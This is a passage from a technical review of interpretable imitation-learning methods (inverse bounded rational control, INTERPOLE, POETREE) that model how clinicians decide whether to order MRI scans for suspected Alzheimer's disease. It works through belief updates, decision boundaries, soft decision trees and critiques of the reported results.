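Jarrett and colleagues' example of such a model is *inverse bounded rational control*. It divides a decision into two parts: the doctor turns observations into a belief, and then turns the belief into an action. Either part can be imperfect. The researcher fixes the reward, the discount, a neutral estimate of the environment dynamics, and default patterns of action and belief. The method learns three numbers, α, β and η, which set the price of three kinds of mental effort or distortion. The modelled doctor maximises

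expected total reward − α · (decision complexity) − β · (bias in assumed dynamics) − η · (surprise)

Each term in brackets is an average *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another.

**Decision complexity** measures how far the doctor's choices depart from a default, such as a guideline. The result is a softmax policy with α as its temperature, tilted towards the default π₀:

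π(a | b) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(Q(b, a)/α)

Suppose scanning has a Q-value 0.2 higher than not scanning, and the default is to scan half the time. With α = 0.1 the doctor scans 88% of the time, and with α = 10 only 50.5%. If the default is instead to scan 20% of the time, the doctor with α = 0.1 scans 65% of the time. Jarrett and colleagues use "flexible" for a doctor with a low α, who readily departs from the default when there is something to gain.

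**Bias in assumed dynamics** measures how far the doctor departs from neutral knowledge about the disease and the tests. The modelled doctor gives each possible account of the dynamics, m, a weight of

σ(m | b, a) ∝ σ₀(m) · exp(K(b, a, m)/β)

where σ₀(m) is its neutral probability and K is the long-run value to expect if m is true. Suppose a test is equally likely to be 80% or 60% accurate, and the long-run values are 5 and 3. With β = 2, the doctor puts the chance of the better test at 73% rather than 50%, and so acts as if the test were about 75% accurate instead of 70%. A small positive β therefore means optimism, a very large one means neutrality, and a small negative one means pessimism.

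**Surprise** measures how far the doctor's new beliefs depart from a default pattern of beliefs. The doctor adapts freely to evidence when η, the weight of the penalty on surprise, is near zero, but a high η discourages changes of mind, so the doctor may settle on a diagnosis before further tests can change it.

### Two reasons for stopping early

Jarrett and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated diagnoses. A patient is either ill or healthy, and each test is right 70% of the time. Each test subtracts 1 unit from the reward, a correct diagnosis adds 10 and a wrong one subtracts 36.

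Two simulated doctors, each with a different flaw, diagnosed illness after two positive tests, when a doctor without these flaws would wait for a third. One was optimistic (β = 1.25) and overreacted to the results. The other weighed the results correctly but had a high penalty for surprise (η = 75), so settled for less certainty.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could not distinguish the two doctors. The true penalty for a wrong diagnosis was 3.6 times the gain from a correct one. The method estimated this ratio at 2.70 for the optimistic doctor and 2.60 for the other, with margins of error of about 0.3, so both appeared to mind mistakes less than they should. When Jarrett and colleagues fixed the reward at its true value, their method recovered the difference between the two biases.

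This shows what a fixed reward can achieve when it is correct. When it is wrong, the method can mistake a preference for a limit on rationality. A doctor who judges the tests perfectly but minds wrong diagnoses less than the fixed reward implies would also stop testing early, and the method would have to attribute this to optimism, dislike of surprise or inconsistency. Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result means that a researcher has to fix something, but it does not show that the reward is the right choice. Rawat and Rust describe a revealed-preference approach that instead recovers the reward together with the cost of acquiring information.

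### Optimism in the scan data

For the Alzheimer's data, Jarrett and colleagues set the cost of a scan at 1 unit and the gain from reaching more than 90% certainty about the patient's condition at 2.5. They found β = 3.86 for all patients together, which suggests some optimism. β was much higher for some groups, at 601.74 for patients with the ApoE4 genetic risk factor, 920.70 for women and 2,265.30 for patients over 75. They conclude that clinicians are much less optimistic about these patients, which agrees with medical knowledge about who is at risk.

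The differences between the groups are smaller than they look. In the example with two possible test accuracies, β = 3.86 would give a 63% chance of choosing the better test. The other values would give between 50.0% and 50.1%, so those three groups are practically neutral and their order means very little. Jarrett and colleagues give no margins of error for these four figures. The study's schedule also probably ruled out many of the missing scans, but with the reward fixed, the method can only attribute their absence to the doctors' limitations.

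Predictive accuracy does not show whether the doctors had these biases. On held-out patients, the method had a precision–recall score of 0.77, against 0.78 to 0.81 for five others, including two that learned only a reward or a reward with the dynamics. The differences were not statistically significant. Jarrett and colleagues use this comparison to show that the readable model loses little accuracy. It also means that unusual priorities fit the doctors' record about as well as biased beliefs do.

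The method can also follow individual patients. Jarrett and colleagues plot each patient's estimated beliefs as a path inside a triangle whose corners are normal functioning, mild impairment and dementia. They compare the doctor's actions with those of a perfectly rational doctor who has the same reward. In one case, they suggest that the patient could have been diagnosed much earlier.

For the missing scan, this gives a fuller answer than CIRL can, including the belief at that visit and the values of both actions. A researcher can also change a rating from "normal" to "questionable" and recalculate, because the beliefs follow from stated probabilities rather than a recurrent network. Planning still requires repeated calculations over a fine grid of beliefs, too many to do by hand, but each point on the grid has a meaning.

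The three learned numbers add little to that answer. They describe a group of doctors over all their decisions, so they can't show that optimism caused this particular omission. Jarrett and colleagues state that the parameters give an "as-if" interpretation, not a factual account of what happens in a clinician's head.

### Forgetting, overlooking and a known goal

A doctor might also skip a scan because they have forgotten a result, which none of these three numbers represents directly. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) model people who reason well from faulty memories. At each step, the person's memory of past observations may change before they form a belief from it, so they can be misled by an observation they had previously remembered correctly.

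To infer how good someone's memory is, Zhu and colleagues track many candidate memory levels and, for each level, many versions of what the person might now remember. Each new action raises the weight of the candidates under which that action was likely. In a simulated maze, where an agent has to remember an object and walk to the matching exit, the method recovered the memory level from fewer than 100 steps.

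This yields the kind of reason people often give for a single mistake, such as that the agent turned left because it had forgotten what it saw. However, Zhu and colleagues assume that the observer knows the environment and how memories decay, and they tested the method only in simulation. Attention raises similar problems. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) models people who plan with a simplified picture of the scene, but gives only preliminary answers about how much behaviour one needs to see before their biases become identifiable.

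Fixing the reward is easier to defend when the researchers set the task themselves. In *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) analysed how 400 older adults said they would walk through a supermarket to buy the ingredients for a dish. A language model converted their words into moves on a map. The shop and the goals were the same for everyone, so the researchers could calculate one set of Q-values and estimate how closely each person's choices followed them. They also used four measures of the effort that went into each part of the route, such as how long the person spoke and paused.

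The method also scores how unexpected each move was, using the negative natural logarithm of the move's probability under the model fitted to that person. A move with a probability of 0.8 scores 0.2, and one with a probability of 0.05 scores 3.0. The scores show where someone departed from an efficient route, but not whether they forgot an item, misread the map or changed their mind. In a hospital, even the departure is harder to identify, because a doctor who skips a scan may be pursuing a goal that the researchers did not set.

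## INTERPOLE: beliefs and decision boundaries

INTERPOLE, the model that Hüyük and colleagues built to explain decisions like the missing scan, describes how each new result changes a doctor's belief about the patient and which beliefs lead to which actions. It does not include a goal. In a keynote talk, van der Schaar (2021), whose laboratory developed the model, said the question behind it was "What are the subjective beliefs of the agent?" The researcher supplies a list of states the patient could be in, and the method learns nearly everything else from the record.

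This split fits the toy example of the two doctors who both ordered no scan. They had different beliefs and different thresholds for scanning, and INTERPOLE estimates both.

### From results to beliefs

The doctor starts with a belief b₁, which gives a probability to each state. After an action a and the observation z that follows it, the belief changes from b to b′:

b′(s′) ∝ O(z | a, s′) · Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

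T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that a patient in state s moves to state s′ after action a. O(z | a, s′) is the probability of observing z if the patient is now in s′. The formula applies Bayes' rule once per visit. The sum accounts for the illness progressing between visits, and multiplying by O gives more weight to the states that make the new result likely. The sign ∝ means that the numbers are then scaled to add up to 1.

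T and O describe the doctor's understanding of the disease and the tests, which can be wrong. Hüyük and colleagues call them *decision dynamics* to distinguish them from the environment dynamics. For example, a doctor who underestimates how often scans miss the disease will be too reassured by a clear scan. The model represents this by using the miss rate the doctor assumes in O, instead of the actual rate.

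For the scan data, INTERPOLE summarises a patient's history as the probabilities of normal functioning, mild cognitive impairment and dementia. With three states, two actions and 12 possible observations, the model has fewer than 90 adjustable numbers. The recurrent clone used for comparison has more than 16,000 in its memory unit alone.

### From beliefs to actions

Each action a has a *mean vector* μ_a, a point in the same space as the beliefs. The nearer the current belief is to an action's mean, the more likely the doctor is to take that action:

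π(a | b) = exp(−η‖b − μ_a‖²) / Σ_a′ exp(−η‖b − μ_a′‖²)

The temperature parameter η works in the opposite direction to λ in the softmax formula for rewards. At η = 0 every action is equally likely, and when η is large the doctor almost always takes the action with the nearest mean.

Beliefs that are equally far from two actions' means form the *decision boundary* between those actions. With three states, the boundary is a straight line across the triangle of possible beliefs. On one side the doctor usually orders a scan, and on the other side usually doesn't.

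A mean vector need not be a possible belief, so it can't always be read as the belief that best justifies an action. Only the boundary between actions and the sharpness of the choice around it have a meaning. In one simulation, Hüyük and colleagues set the mean for declaring a patient healthy at 1.3 on the scale of confidence in health, although probabilities stop at 1. They chose 1.3 because the mean for further monitoring was 0.5, which puts the halfway point at 0.9, the confidence at which the simulated doctor stops monitoring.

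### Two negative tests

Suppose a patient is either ill or healthy, and the doctor can test again or stop and declare the patient healthy. The doctor starts out thinking that illness and health are equally likely, and believes the test is right 80% of the time for both ill and healthy patients. The illness doesn't change between tests, so T can be ignored.

After one negative result, illness has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and health has a weight of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. The belief in illness is therefore 0.10/0.50 = 0.20. After a second negative result, the weights are 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the belief falls to 0.06.

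Let the mean for testing again have 0.35 on illness and 0.65 on health, and the mean for stopping have 0 and 1. The temperature parameter η is 50. After one negative result, the squared distance to "test again" is 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045, and the squared distance to "stop" is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. The probability of testing again is then

exp(−50 × 0.045) / [exp(−50 × 0.045) + exp(−50 × 0.08)] = 0.85

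| Results so far | Belief in illness | Squared distance to "test again" | Squared distance to "stop" | Most likely action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One negative | 0.20 | 0.045 | 0.080 | test again (85%) |
| Two negatives | 0.06 | 0.170 | 0.007 | stop (over 99%) |
| One negative, one positive | 0.50 | 0.045 | 0.500 | test again (over 99%) |

The boundary lies halfway between the two means, at a 17.5% belief in illness. With two actions, the formula is a logistic regression on the belief. In this example, the log-odds of testing again are 70 × (b − 0.175), where b is the belief in illness. If η were 5 instead of 50, the boundary would not move, but the 70 would become 7, and the doctor would test again only 54% of the time after one negative result.

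The doctor stopped after the second test because its negative result lowered the belief in illness from 20% to 6%, below the 17.5% at which this doctor stops testing. A positive result would have brought the belief back to 50%, and the doctor would have tested again. This explanation includes the factors in the case, compares stopping with testing again, and traces the change of action to a result in the file.

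However, INTERPOLE does not explain why a decision boundary lies where it does. A doctor might stop at 17.5% because tests are expensive, because the illness is mild or because a guideline sets the figure, and the model cannot distinguish these reasons. Reward functions address that question, but they are ambiguous.

### Fitting both parts at once

In a real record, both the beliefs and the boundary are unknown. Hüyük and colleagues estimate them together, by looking for the parameters that make the whole record most probable. If one knew each patient's true states s₁, s₂ and so on, the logarithm of that probability would be

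log b₁(s₁) + Σ_t [ log T(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) + log O(z_{t+1} | a_t, s_{t+1}) ] + Σ_t log π(a_t | b_t)

Everything before the last sum measures how well T and O account for the patients' results. The last sum measures how well the beliefs and boundaries account for the doctors' actions, and it also depends on T and O because they determine each belief b_t.

The true states are hidden, so the researchers use *expectation-maximisation*, a standard procedure for fitting models with missing data:

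1. Start with random values for T, O and b₁, and with nearly identical mean vectors.
2. With the current values, calculate how probable each state was at each of a patient's visits. This is the expectation step.
3. Weight the formula above by those probabilities, add a term for how plausible the parameters were beforehand, and adjust all the parameters to raise the total. This is the maximisation step.
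4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the total stops rising.

The probabilities in step 2 estimate what was really wrong with the patient, based on the entire record, including later visits. They differ from the doctor's belief b_t, which depends only on what the doctor had seen by time t.

Step 3 is also why the model has boundaries instead of rewards. Each belief follows from the previous one by simple arithmetic, much as one layer of a neural network feeds the next, so it takes little computation to find how a small change in O would alter the probability of every later action. If the policy came from a reward, this calculation would have to pass through the Q-values. Hüyük and colleagues prove that a single adjustment would then be at least as hard as solving the entire planning problem under partial observability.

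They present the result as the most plausible explanation of the behaviour, meaning the most probable set of parameters. They stress that T and O are the doctor's own because they are fitted to the actions as well as the results. This is only partly true, because the formula also rewards T and O for predicting what really happened to the patients. This pulls the estimate of a mistaken doctor's ideas some way towards the facts, and the mistake has to show clearly in the doctor's actions to overcome the pull.

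### A doctor who trusts the test too much

Suppose the test in the example misses 40% of ill patients, but the doctor still thinks it misses 20%. The test is still right about healthy patients 80% of the time. After two negative results, an analyst who uses the true rates gives illness a weight of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and health a weight of 0.64, so the chance of illness is 20%. The analyst concludes that this doctor stops at 80% confidence in health, when the doctor was 94% confident. The analyst has mistaken a misinformed doctor for a careless one, and the two problems call for different remedies.

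The two accounts can't be told apart from a record that ends after two negative results, because both predict that the doctor stops there, but they can be from longer records. For this doctor, a positive result exactly cancels a negative one. So if the results are negative, positive, negative, positive, negative and negative, the doctor ends with a 6% belief in illness and stops. By the true rates, a positive result counts for more than a negative one, so the chance of illness at the end is 36%. But by the same rates it was 33% after the first negative result, when the doctor went on testing. No single boundary explains why the doctor would test again at 33% and stop at 36%, but the doctor's own rates explain both decisions.

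Hüyük and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind, with 1,000 patients and a test that is wrong 40% of the time for both ill and healthy patients. The simulated doctor thinks the test misses only 20% of ill patients. Starting from an even belief, the doctor becomes 90% confident that a patient is healthy after two negative results, and stops there. Under the true error rates, that confidence should be 69%. INTERPOLE placed the boundary at about 90%. A rival method that estimated the true dynamics before fitting boundaries placed it at about 70%.

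They also simulated a doctor who knows the test's true error rates. Because they had built both doctors, they could compare the estimated beliefs with the real ones, which is impossible with patients' files. *Belief mismatch* is the total Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and estimated beliefs over a case, and *policy mismatch* is the same for the action probabilities. Lower is better, and the figures are in thousandths:

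| Method | Unbiased doctor: beliefs | Unbiased doctor: policy | Biased doctor: beliefs | Biased doctor: policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent clone | – | 6.7 | – | 191.8 |
| Dynamics first, then boundaries | 42.7 | 47.9 | 83.2 | 125.4 |
| Dynamics first, then a reward | 42.7 | 62.1 | 83.2 | 144.0 |
| Offline method for rewards | 26.1 | 2.1 | 84.9 | 62.8 |
| INTERPOLE | 0.6 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

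The second method uses the same kind of boundaries as INTERPOLE, so the gap between the two methods comes from INTERPOLE fitting everything jointly. The gap is large even for the unbiased doctor, presumably because 100 simulated cases are too few to estimate the dynamics well without also using the doctor's reactions to each result.

The methods differed far less in how well they predicted when the doctor would stop. For the unbiased doctor, the errors ranged from 5.38 for INTERPOLE to 6.41 for the worst method. For the biased doctor, the recurrent clone had an error of 2.22, against 2.14 for INTERPOLE. The offline method for rewards nearly matched INTERPOLE on the unbiased doctor, with an error of 5.42, but its belief mismatch was more than 40 times as large as INTERPOLE's. Someone who saw only the actions would have had little basis for choosing between those two explanations.

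These conditions favour INTERPOLE, because both simulated doctors decide by exactly the formulas it assumes and the researchers gave it the true T and η. For the biased doctor they also gave it the true starting belief, because they had found during training that different combinations of starting belief and test accuracy could fit equally well. In the toy example, there is a similar trade-off between the starting belief and the stopping threshold. A doctor who starts at a 20% chance of illness and stops at 98.5% confidence in health stops after the same results as one who starts at 50% and stops at 94%. For the real scan data, the researchers had to estimate the starting belief along with everything else. The simulation therefore shows that INTERPOLE can recover a biased belief when it is given some of the true values, but not how well it does without them.

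### Four patients and two audits

Hüyük and colleagues then fitted INTERPOLE to the ADNI scan data, which covered 1,737 patients before cleaning. They fixed η at 1 and used the distance between the two means to represent how consistent the doctors were. This doesn't change the model when there are only two actions. They drew each patient's history as a path of beliefs inside the triangle and described four examples.

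A typical healthy patient stays close to the boundary at every visit but the first, and has an MRI at about half of the visits. A typical deteriorating patient moves from mild impairment towards dementia, well inside the region where doctors order scans, and has a scan at every visit. The third example is the patient whose scan at visit three made impairment nearly certain. According to the fitted policy, doctors would usually have scanned this patient at the first two visits too.

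The fourth patient had a scan at every visit, and the third and last scans barely changed the belief. The model can also calculate how the belief would have changed if a scan had turned out differently. This patient's ratings already suggested impairment, so a different result could have moved the belief sharply towards mild impairment, which made the scans worth having. A clone can't make this calculation because it predicts actions and has no beliefs.

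Decisions about the healthy patient are harder to explain because they fall close to the decision boundary, where scanning and not scanning are almost equally likely. The model explains why the doctor sometimes ordered a scan and sometimes didn't, but not why the doctor ordered one in March and none in September.

The researchers used the same paths to derive two measures for auditing care. They count a diagnosis as late if the doctor ordered no MRI at a visit where an MRI was the more likely action, and a later MRI raised the belief in one diagnosis to at least 90%. By this measure, 6.5% of patients got a late diagnosis. They count a scan as uninformative if its result did not significantly change the belief and no other result could have. They found that 19% of scans were uninformative.

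Late diagnoses were more common among patients over 75 and among those who showed signs of impairment at the first visit (9.3% in both groups). The second group also had the highest rate of uninformative scans, at 26%, perhaps because doctors watched these patients more closely. The figures for men and women are inconsistent. In one breakdown, 7.2% of women and 6.0% of men were diagnosed late, which would make women about half of the patients with late diagnoses. In another, women are 39% of those patients.

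Both headline figures depend on definitions that could reasonably be different. A diagnosis is judged late by comparison with what most doctors in the data do. The definition also counts a revealing later scan against the doctor, even though the patient's brain may have looked normal a year earlier. For scans, the researchers call a change insignificant if it is more than half a standard deviation below the average change. If the changes followed a bell curve, 31% of scans would fall below that threshold however informative scans were in general. Only the second condition, which concerns results the scan might have produced, lowers that share.

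A more serious difficulty is that the model leaves out the study's scanning schedule, which depends on a participant's diagnosis at screening, according to ADNI's *Protocols, Phases, and Schedules*. For the first phase, ADNI's *MRI Technical Procedures Manual* (2010) sets more rounds of scans for people with mild impairment than for anyone else. The model could therefore attribute these extra scans to a belief that mild impairment calls for them, when they are partly due to the schedule. Some of the "late" diagnoses may also belong to patients whose next scan was not yet due.

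The 19% is doubtful for a related reason. ADNI scans people to measure how their brains change, and the outcomes listed for its second phase include the rate of change in hippocampal volume. A scan can therefore be useful to the study without changing the diagnosis. Neither figure is good evidence of how well doctors use MRI in ordinary care, but both show what the method could measure in a hospital where doctors decide who gets a scan.

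INTERPOLE had an AUROC of 0.60 on these data, compared with 0.61 for the recurrent clone and 0.51 to 0.54 for the other three methods. INTERPOLE was therefore readable with almost no loss of accuracy, but none of the five methods did much better than chance. INTERPOLE's scores also differ from paper to paper.

### What nine clinicians preferred

Hüyük and colleagues also asked nine clinicians from the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and China what they thought of the pictures. The clinicians saw a short introduction to beliefs, rewards and boundaries, but did not know which method the researchers had developed.

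For the first question, they read a hypothesis about one patient, that mild impairment "only became apparent after the first MRI", and said which of three displays expressed it most readily: the latest measurements, a table of all measurements, or the path of beliefs in the triangle. All nine chose the path of beliefs.

The second hypothesis was that doctors are less likely to order an MRI the more normal a patient appears. Seven clinicians thought a triangle with a decision boundary expressed this better than a table of rewards, and two preferred the table. In that table, the reward for ordering an MRI was −0.149 for a normal patient and 0.475 for one with mild impairment, while the reward for not ordering one was about −0.1 in every state.

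The first result is clear even with so few people. The second is weaker, because if all nine people had chosen at random, at least seven would have picked the boundary about 9% of the time. The second result also concerns only one table of rewards, and a graph of the same rewards might have done better.

Both questions stated the hypothesis and asked which display conveyed it best. The answers are therefore evidence of how well the displays communicate the hypothesis, not of whether it is true. One of the nine votes for the path of beliefs even came from the clinician who rejected the hypothesis. To test whether the model helps people understand decisions, researchers would have to give them a task that uses it, such as predicting what a doctor will do next or spotting a deliberately altered explanation. They would also have to ask the doctors who treated the patients whether the beliefs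 are right.

The written comments are more critical than the votes. One clinician asked how the researchers had calculated the dots in the triangle, and another asked how they had obtained the boundary. A third pointed out that the triangle shows the least actual data of the three displays. This clinician also objected that it draws a direct line from normal functioning to dementia, although most people would picture a progression through mild impairment.

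### Who chooses the states?

INTERPOLE can only describe beliefs about states that the researcher has listed. Pace and colleagues count this among its restrictive assumptions, along with the need for few variables. Hüyük and colleagues anticipated the objection, replying that they model the states a doctor reasons with, not the true states of a disease, which may be endlessly complicated or impossible to discover. They add that the medical literature makes the doctor's states clear for many diseases, and that using these states is a large part of what makes the model readable.

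This answer is good as long as the list covers what the doctor has in mind. But according to the clinician who disputed the hypothesis, an MRI is meant to exclude other causes of impairment, and the triangle has no corner for them. If a doctor orders a scan to look for a brain tumour, INTERPOLE can only represent the decision as a belief about dementia, and that belief will look as clear on the triangle as a correct one.

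The fitting formula does not determine which state is "dementia", because it gives the same total if two states swap places throughout. A researcher has to justify that label separately, for example by checking that the learned O links the state to severe ratings and a small hippocampus.

Simplified observations cause a similar problem. The patient in the survey had a dementia score of 1.0 at the first visit, 1.5 at the second and 2.0 at the third, when the first scan took place. The clinician suspected that this slight worsening had prompted the scan. But INTERPOLE receives only the category, which was "questionable impairment" at all three visits, so it could not have found this reason even if it was the real one.

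### Effective beliefs and real ones

Hüyük and colleagues offer INTERPOLE only as a way to compare patients and groups, not as a record of doctors' real intentions. It may describe a doctor as "94% confident" even if the doctor never thought in percentages. INTERPOLE also assumes less about the doctor than inverse reinforcement learning does, because neither the beliefs nor the decision boundaries have to be correct or optimal.

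Clinical guidelines often take the form of a decision tree with a vague step, such as ordering a further test if there is a "significant risk" of disease. INTERPOLE can represent such a tree, and the boundary it learns estimates the risk level at which doctors act on that step in practice. In the paper's toy example, a significant risk is anything above 17.5%. A hospital could compare this threshold between departments, even if no doctor had ever had a number in mind.

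Whether the inferred beliefs match the doctor's own matters more when the question is why one particular patient had no scan. The simulated cases show that two methods can predict a doctor's actions about equally well but infer quite different beliefs. INTERPOLE inferred the right beliefs in those cases because the simulated doctors worked as the model assumes, and nobody has shown that real doctors do.

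### The step from the file to the triangle

Pace and colleagues also argue that describing decisions through boundaries between beliefs leaves the link from observations to actions unclear. The clinicians who asked where the dots came from had much the same complaint. A reader can see that a belief crossed a boundary, but not which of the ratings and scans in the file changed it.

"Obscure" is a little harsh, because the calculation Hüyük and colleagues made for the fourth patient shows what the belief would have been after a different result, and anyone with the values of T and O can repeat it for any entry in the file. In the example with two negative tests, the calculation fits on two lines. With three states, 12 possible observations and a belief that depends on every earlier visit, the arithmetic is still simple, but there is too much of it to follow at a glance. A clinician would need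 software to learn that a "normal" rating at the second visit kept the patient below the line.

The problem grows with the number of measurements. The scan data have two measurements, grouped into 12 combinations, and O contains a probability for each combination in each state after each action. Eight measurements with three levels each would give 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations. Pace and colleagues found that INTERPOLE failed to recover a simulated treatment rule with many variables. Their own model doesn't use beliefs and applies its thresholds directly to the recorded measurements.

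## POETREE: decision trees that carry a patient's history

Pace and colleagues published POETREE (Policy Extraction through decision Trees) in 2022. It describes decisions with a tree of thresholds on the recorded measurements, a format clinicians already know from published guidelines. An ordinary tree has no memory of earlier visits, so POETREE also passes a summary of the patient's past from each visit to the next.

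### Soft branches

An ordinary decision tree sends each patient down exactly one path. This makes it hard to train by small adjustments, because moving a threshold slightly usually changes nothing and occasionally sends a patient the other way. Pace and colleagues therefore use a *soft* tree, like the one that Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, trained to imitate neural networks. Each branching point has a *gate*, which gives the probability of going right:

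p = σ(v) = 1 / (1 + e^(−v)), where v = w · x + b

Here x lists the inputs, w holds one weight for each input, and b is a constant. A gate value v of 0 gives an even chance of going left or right, and a value of 2 sends the patient right with probability 0.88.

Suppose the tree has one gate and two leaves. The right leaf recommends a scan with probability 0.9 and the left leaf with probability 0.2. A patient with a gate value of 2 goes right with probability 0.88, so the tree recommends a scan with probability 0.88 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.2, or about 0.82. In a deeper tree, the probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the gate probabilities on the path to it.

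One can also ignore the mixture and use only the most probable leaf, which here gives 0.9. Frosst and Hinton found that averaging over all the leaves was marginally more accurate, but explaining the average requires every gate in the tree, while explaining one leaf requires only the gates on the path to it. Pace and colleagues follow Frosst and Hinton in predicting from the most probable leaf.

### What each leaf contains

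A POETREE leaf contains a probability for each action, a summary of the patient's history, and a prediction of the next observation. At the next visit, the gates take the summary and the new observation as inputs.

A simple treatment rule shows how the summary works. Suppose a doctor treats a patient if any of the last three tests was positive. A tree that looks only at today's test can't follow this rule, but a tree with four leaves can, if its summary is the number of further visits at which treatment is due:

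| Today's test | Summary from last visit | Action | Summary for next visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | any | treat | 2 |
| Negative | 2 | treat | 1 |
| Negative | 1 | treat | 0 |
| Negative | 0 | don't treat | 0 |

The summary in this example has an obvious meaning, but in a trained tree it is a list of numbers between −1 and 1, learned to improve the tree's predictions. Pace and colleagues used eight such numbers for the scan data.

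Each leaf's predicted observation is mostly a forecast of the patient's next recorded observation, although the POETREE paper describes it as what the doctor expects to happen. Training penalises the difference between the predicted and recorded observations, and adds a second penalty when the predicted one would lead to a different action. Each leaf has only one prediction, rather than one for scanning and another for not scanning, so the tree can't explain a choice by comparing the outcomes of the two actions, the way counterfactual inverse reinforcement learning can.

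### Growing the tree

Training makes the recorded actions probable in the leaves that patients are likely to reach. For one visit, the main part of the quantity to minimise is

L = −Σ_l P_l · log π_l(a)

where P_l is the probability of reaching leaf l and π_l(a) is the probability that leaf l gives to the doctor's recorded action. The penalties for the predicted observations are added to this. The computer also has to find the shape of the tree:

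1. Start with a small tree and adjust all its numbers to reduce the total.
2. Replace one leaf with a gate and two new leaves, which start close to the old leaf's values, and adjust only the new parts.
3. Keep the split if it improves predictions for a separate set of patients. Otherwise undo it.
4. When no further split helps, adjust the whole tree again and remove the branches that patients rarely reach.

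On the scan data, the trees had an average depth of 3.3 and 122 adjustable parameters, about 40% fewer than a tree of the same depth with every branch filled in. Pace and colleagues call the training "temperamental". Training failed from some starting values, so they restarted it when early results did not improve.

### The version a clinician reads

The trained tree is still hard to read, because every gate combines all the measurements with the history summary. To simplify each gate, Pace and colleagues first add the summary's contribution to the constant b, which gives a separate tree for each patient and visit. Then they keep only the measurement with the largest weight and turn the gate into a yes-or-no threshold.

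Suppose a gate has the value

v = −1 + (history) + 2.5 × (small hippocampus) + 2 × (rating)

A small hippocampus counts as 1 and any other as 0. The rating is 0 for normal, 0.5 for questionable and 1 for severe. For a patient whose history contributes −0.5, the new constant is −1.5. If this patient has a small hippocampus and a questionable rating, v is −1.5 + 2.5 + 1 = 2, as in the earlier example.

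The hippocampus has the largest weight, so the readable gate keeps it and drops the rating. The threshold is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, which means "go right if the hippocampus is small". This patient goes right in both versions. Another patient with the same history, but with a severe rating and a hippocampus of normal size, has a gate value of −1.5 + 2 = 0.5. The trained tree sends that other patient right with probability 0.62, while the readable tree sends them left. An explanation based on the readable tree would describe the path that was less likely in the trained tree.

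The simplification also removes the probabilities at the gates, so a patient just past a threshold is treated the same as one far beyond it. Some histories produce impossible thresholds. If the history contributed +1.5 instead of −0.5, the threshold would be −0.2 and every patient would go right. Pace and colleagues remove branches that no patient can reach, along with contradictory combinations, such as a small hippocampus followed by one that is not small.

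On the scan data, the trained tree matched 77.6% of the doctors' decisions and the simplified tree matched 74.7%. On the antibiotic data, the figures were 79.9% and 75.9%. Using the predicted observations to set the thresholds recovered less than one percentage point on each dataset, and makes the thresholds depend on another number the reader can't see.

In their main comparison, Pace and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.62 for the tree before simplification. The simplified, readable tree scored 0.59, the same as their recurrent network, though neither model predicted scans well. Pace and colleagues could close the gap between the two versions of the tree by pushing the smaller weights towards zero during training, but both versions then had an AUROC of 0.52, losing most of their ability to predict.

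The loss can be larger. When Matsson and colleagues retested the method, they found that the simplification "drastically reduced" performance and left it out. Their results are therefore for a tree that clinicians can't easily read.

### Three patients

Pace and colleagues illustrate the readable tree with three typical patients from the scan data.

Patient A is healthy, with a normal rating and an average hippocampus on the first scan. The tree recommends no further scans unless signs of impairment appear.

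Patient B has mild impairment that progresses to dementia. The hippocampus is small throughout, and the rating is questionable until the last visit, when it becomes severe. While the rating is still questionable, the tree recommends another scan to follow the disease. Because of this history, a change in the rating at the next visit could lead to another scan even if the hippocampus then looked acceptable.

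Patient C has a severe rating and a small hippocampus at the first visit, which is enough to diagnose dementia. The tree recommends no more scans unless the patient unexpectedly improves.

The rule for Patient C is to stop scanning once the diagnosis is certain. A tree needs only one gate for this, leading from a severe rating to a leaf with a low probability of a scan. Several leaves can lead to the same action, so the tree can have separate leaves for Patient A and Patient C, who go without scans for opposite reasons.

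INTERPOLE has difficulty with this rule because its boundary is a single straight line across the triangle of beliefs. A doctor who scans only while the diagnosis is uncertain would order a scan in the middle of the triangle but not near any corner, where one condition is almost certain. But if all three corners are on the "no scan" side of a straight line, so is the rest of the triangle.

A straight boundary could represent a weaker rule, under which doctors scan only patients near the corner for mild impairment. But that rule would put the entire edge between normal functioning and dementia on the "no scan" side, including patients who seem equally likely to be healthy or to have dementia. A scan could be especially useful for those patients.

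### A test with a known rule

With real patients, nobody can check whether the tree has found the doctors' rule, so Pace and colleagues simulated 1,000 patients over nine visits, using the treatment rule from the table above. Each visit also produced ten measurements that the simulated doctor ignored. POETREE predicted treatment with an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.84 for INTERPOLE and 0.98 for a recurrent network.

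This shows that a tree with a memory can learn a rule that depends on past visits. It is less informative as a comparison with INTERPOLE, because the simulated doctor counts visits since a positive test rather than acting on a belief about the illness. INTERPOLE's own simulations favoured INTERPOLE.

POETREE also needed a more complicated memory here. The table shows that four leaves with fixed summaries are enough in principle, but Pace and colleagues had trouble training such a tree. They instead used leaves that calculate the new summary from the old one through a grid of weights, which makes the summary harder to interpret.

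### Visits that break the pattern

A model of usual practice can help identify unusual decisions, such as the 8.4% of visits in the scan data where POETREE predicted an MRI with 90% certainty and the doctor ordered none. Sometimes a later MRI made up for the missing one, so Pace and colleagues suggest that doctors investigated 6.7% of patients late. This is close to the 6.5% that Hüyük and colleagues found with INTERPOLE. The agreement only weakly supports either figure, because both models used nearly the same records and neither included the study's scanning schedule.

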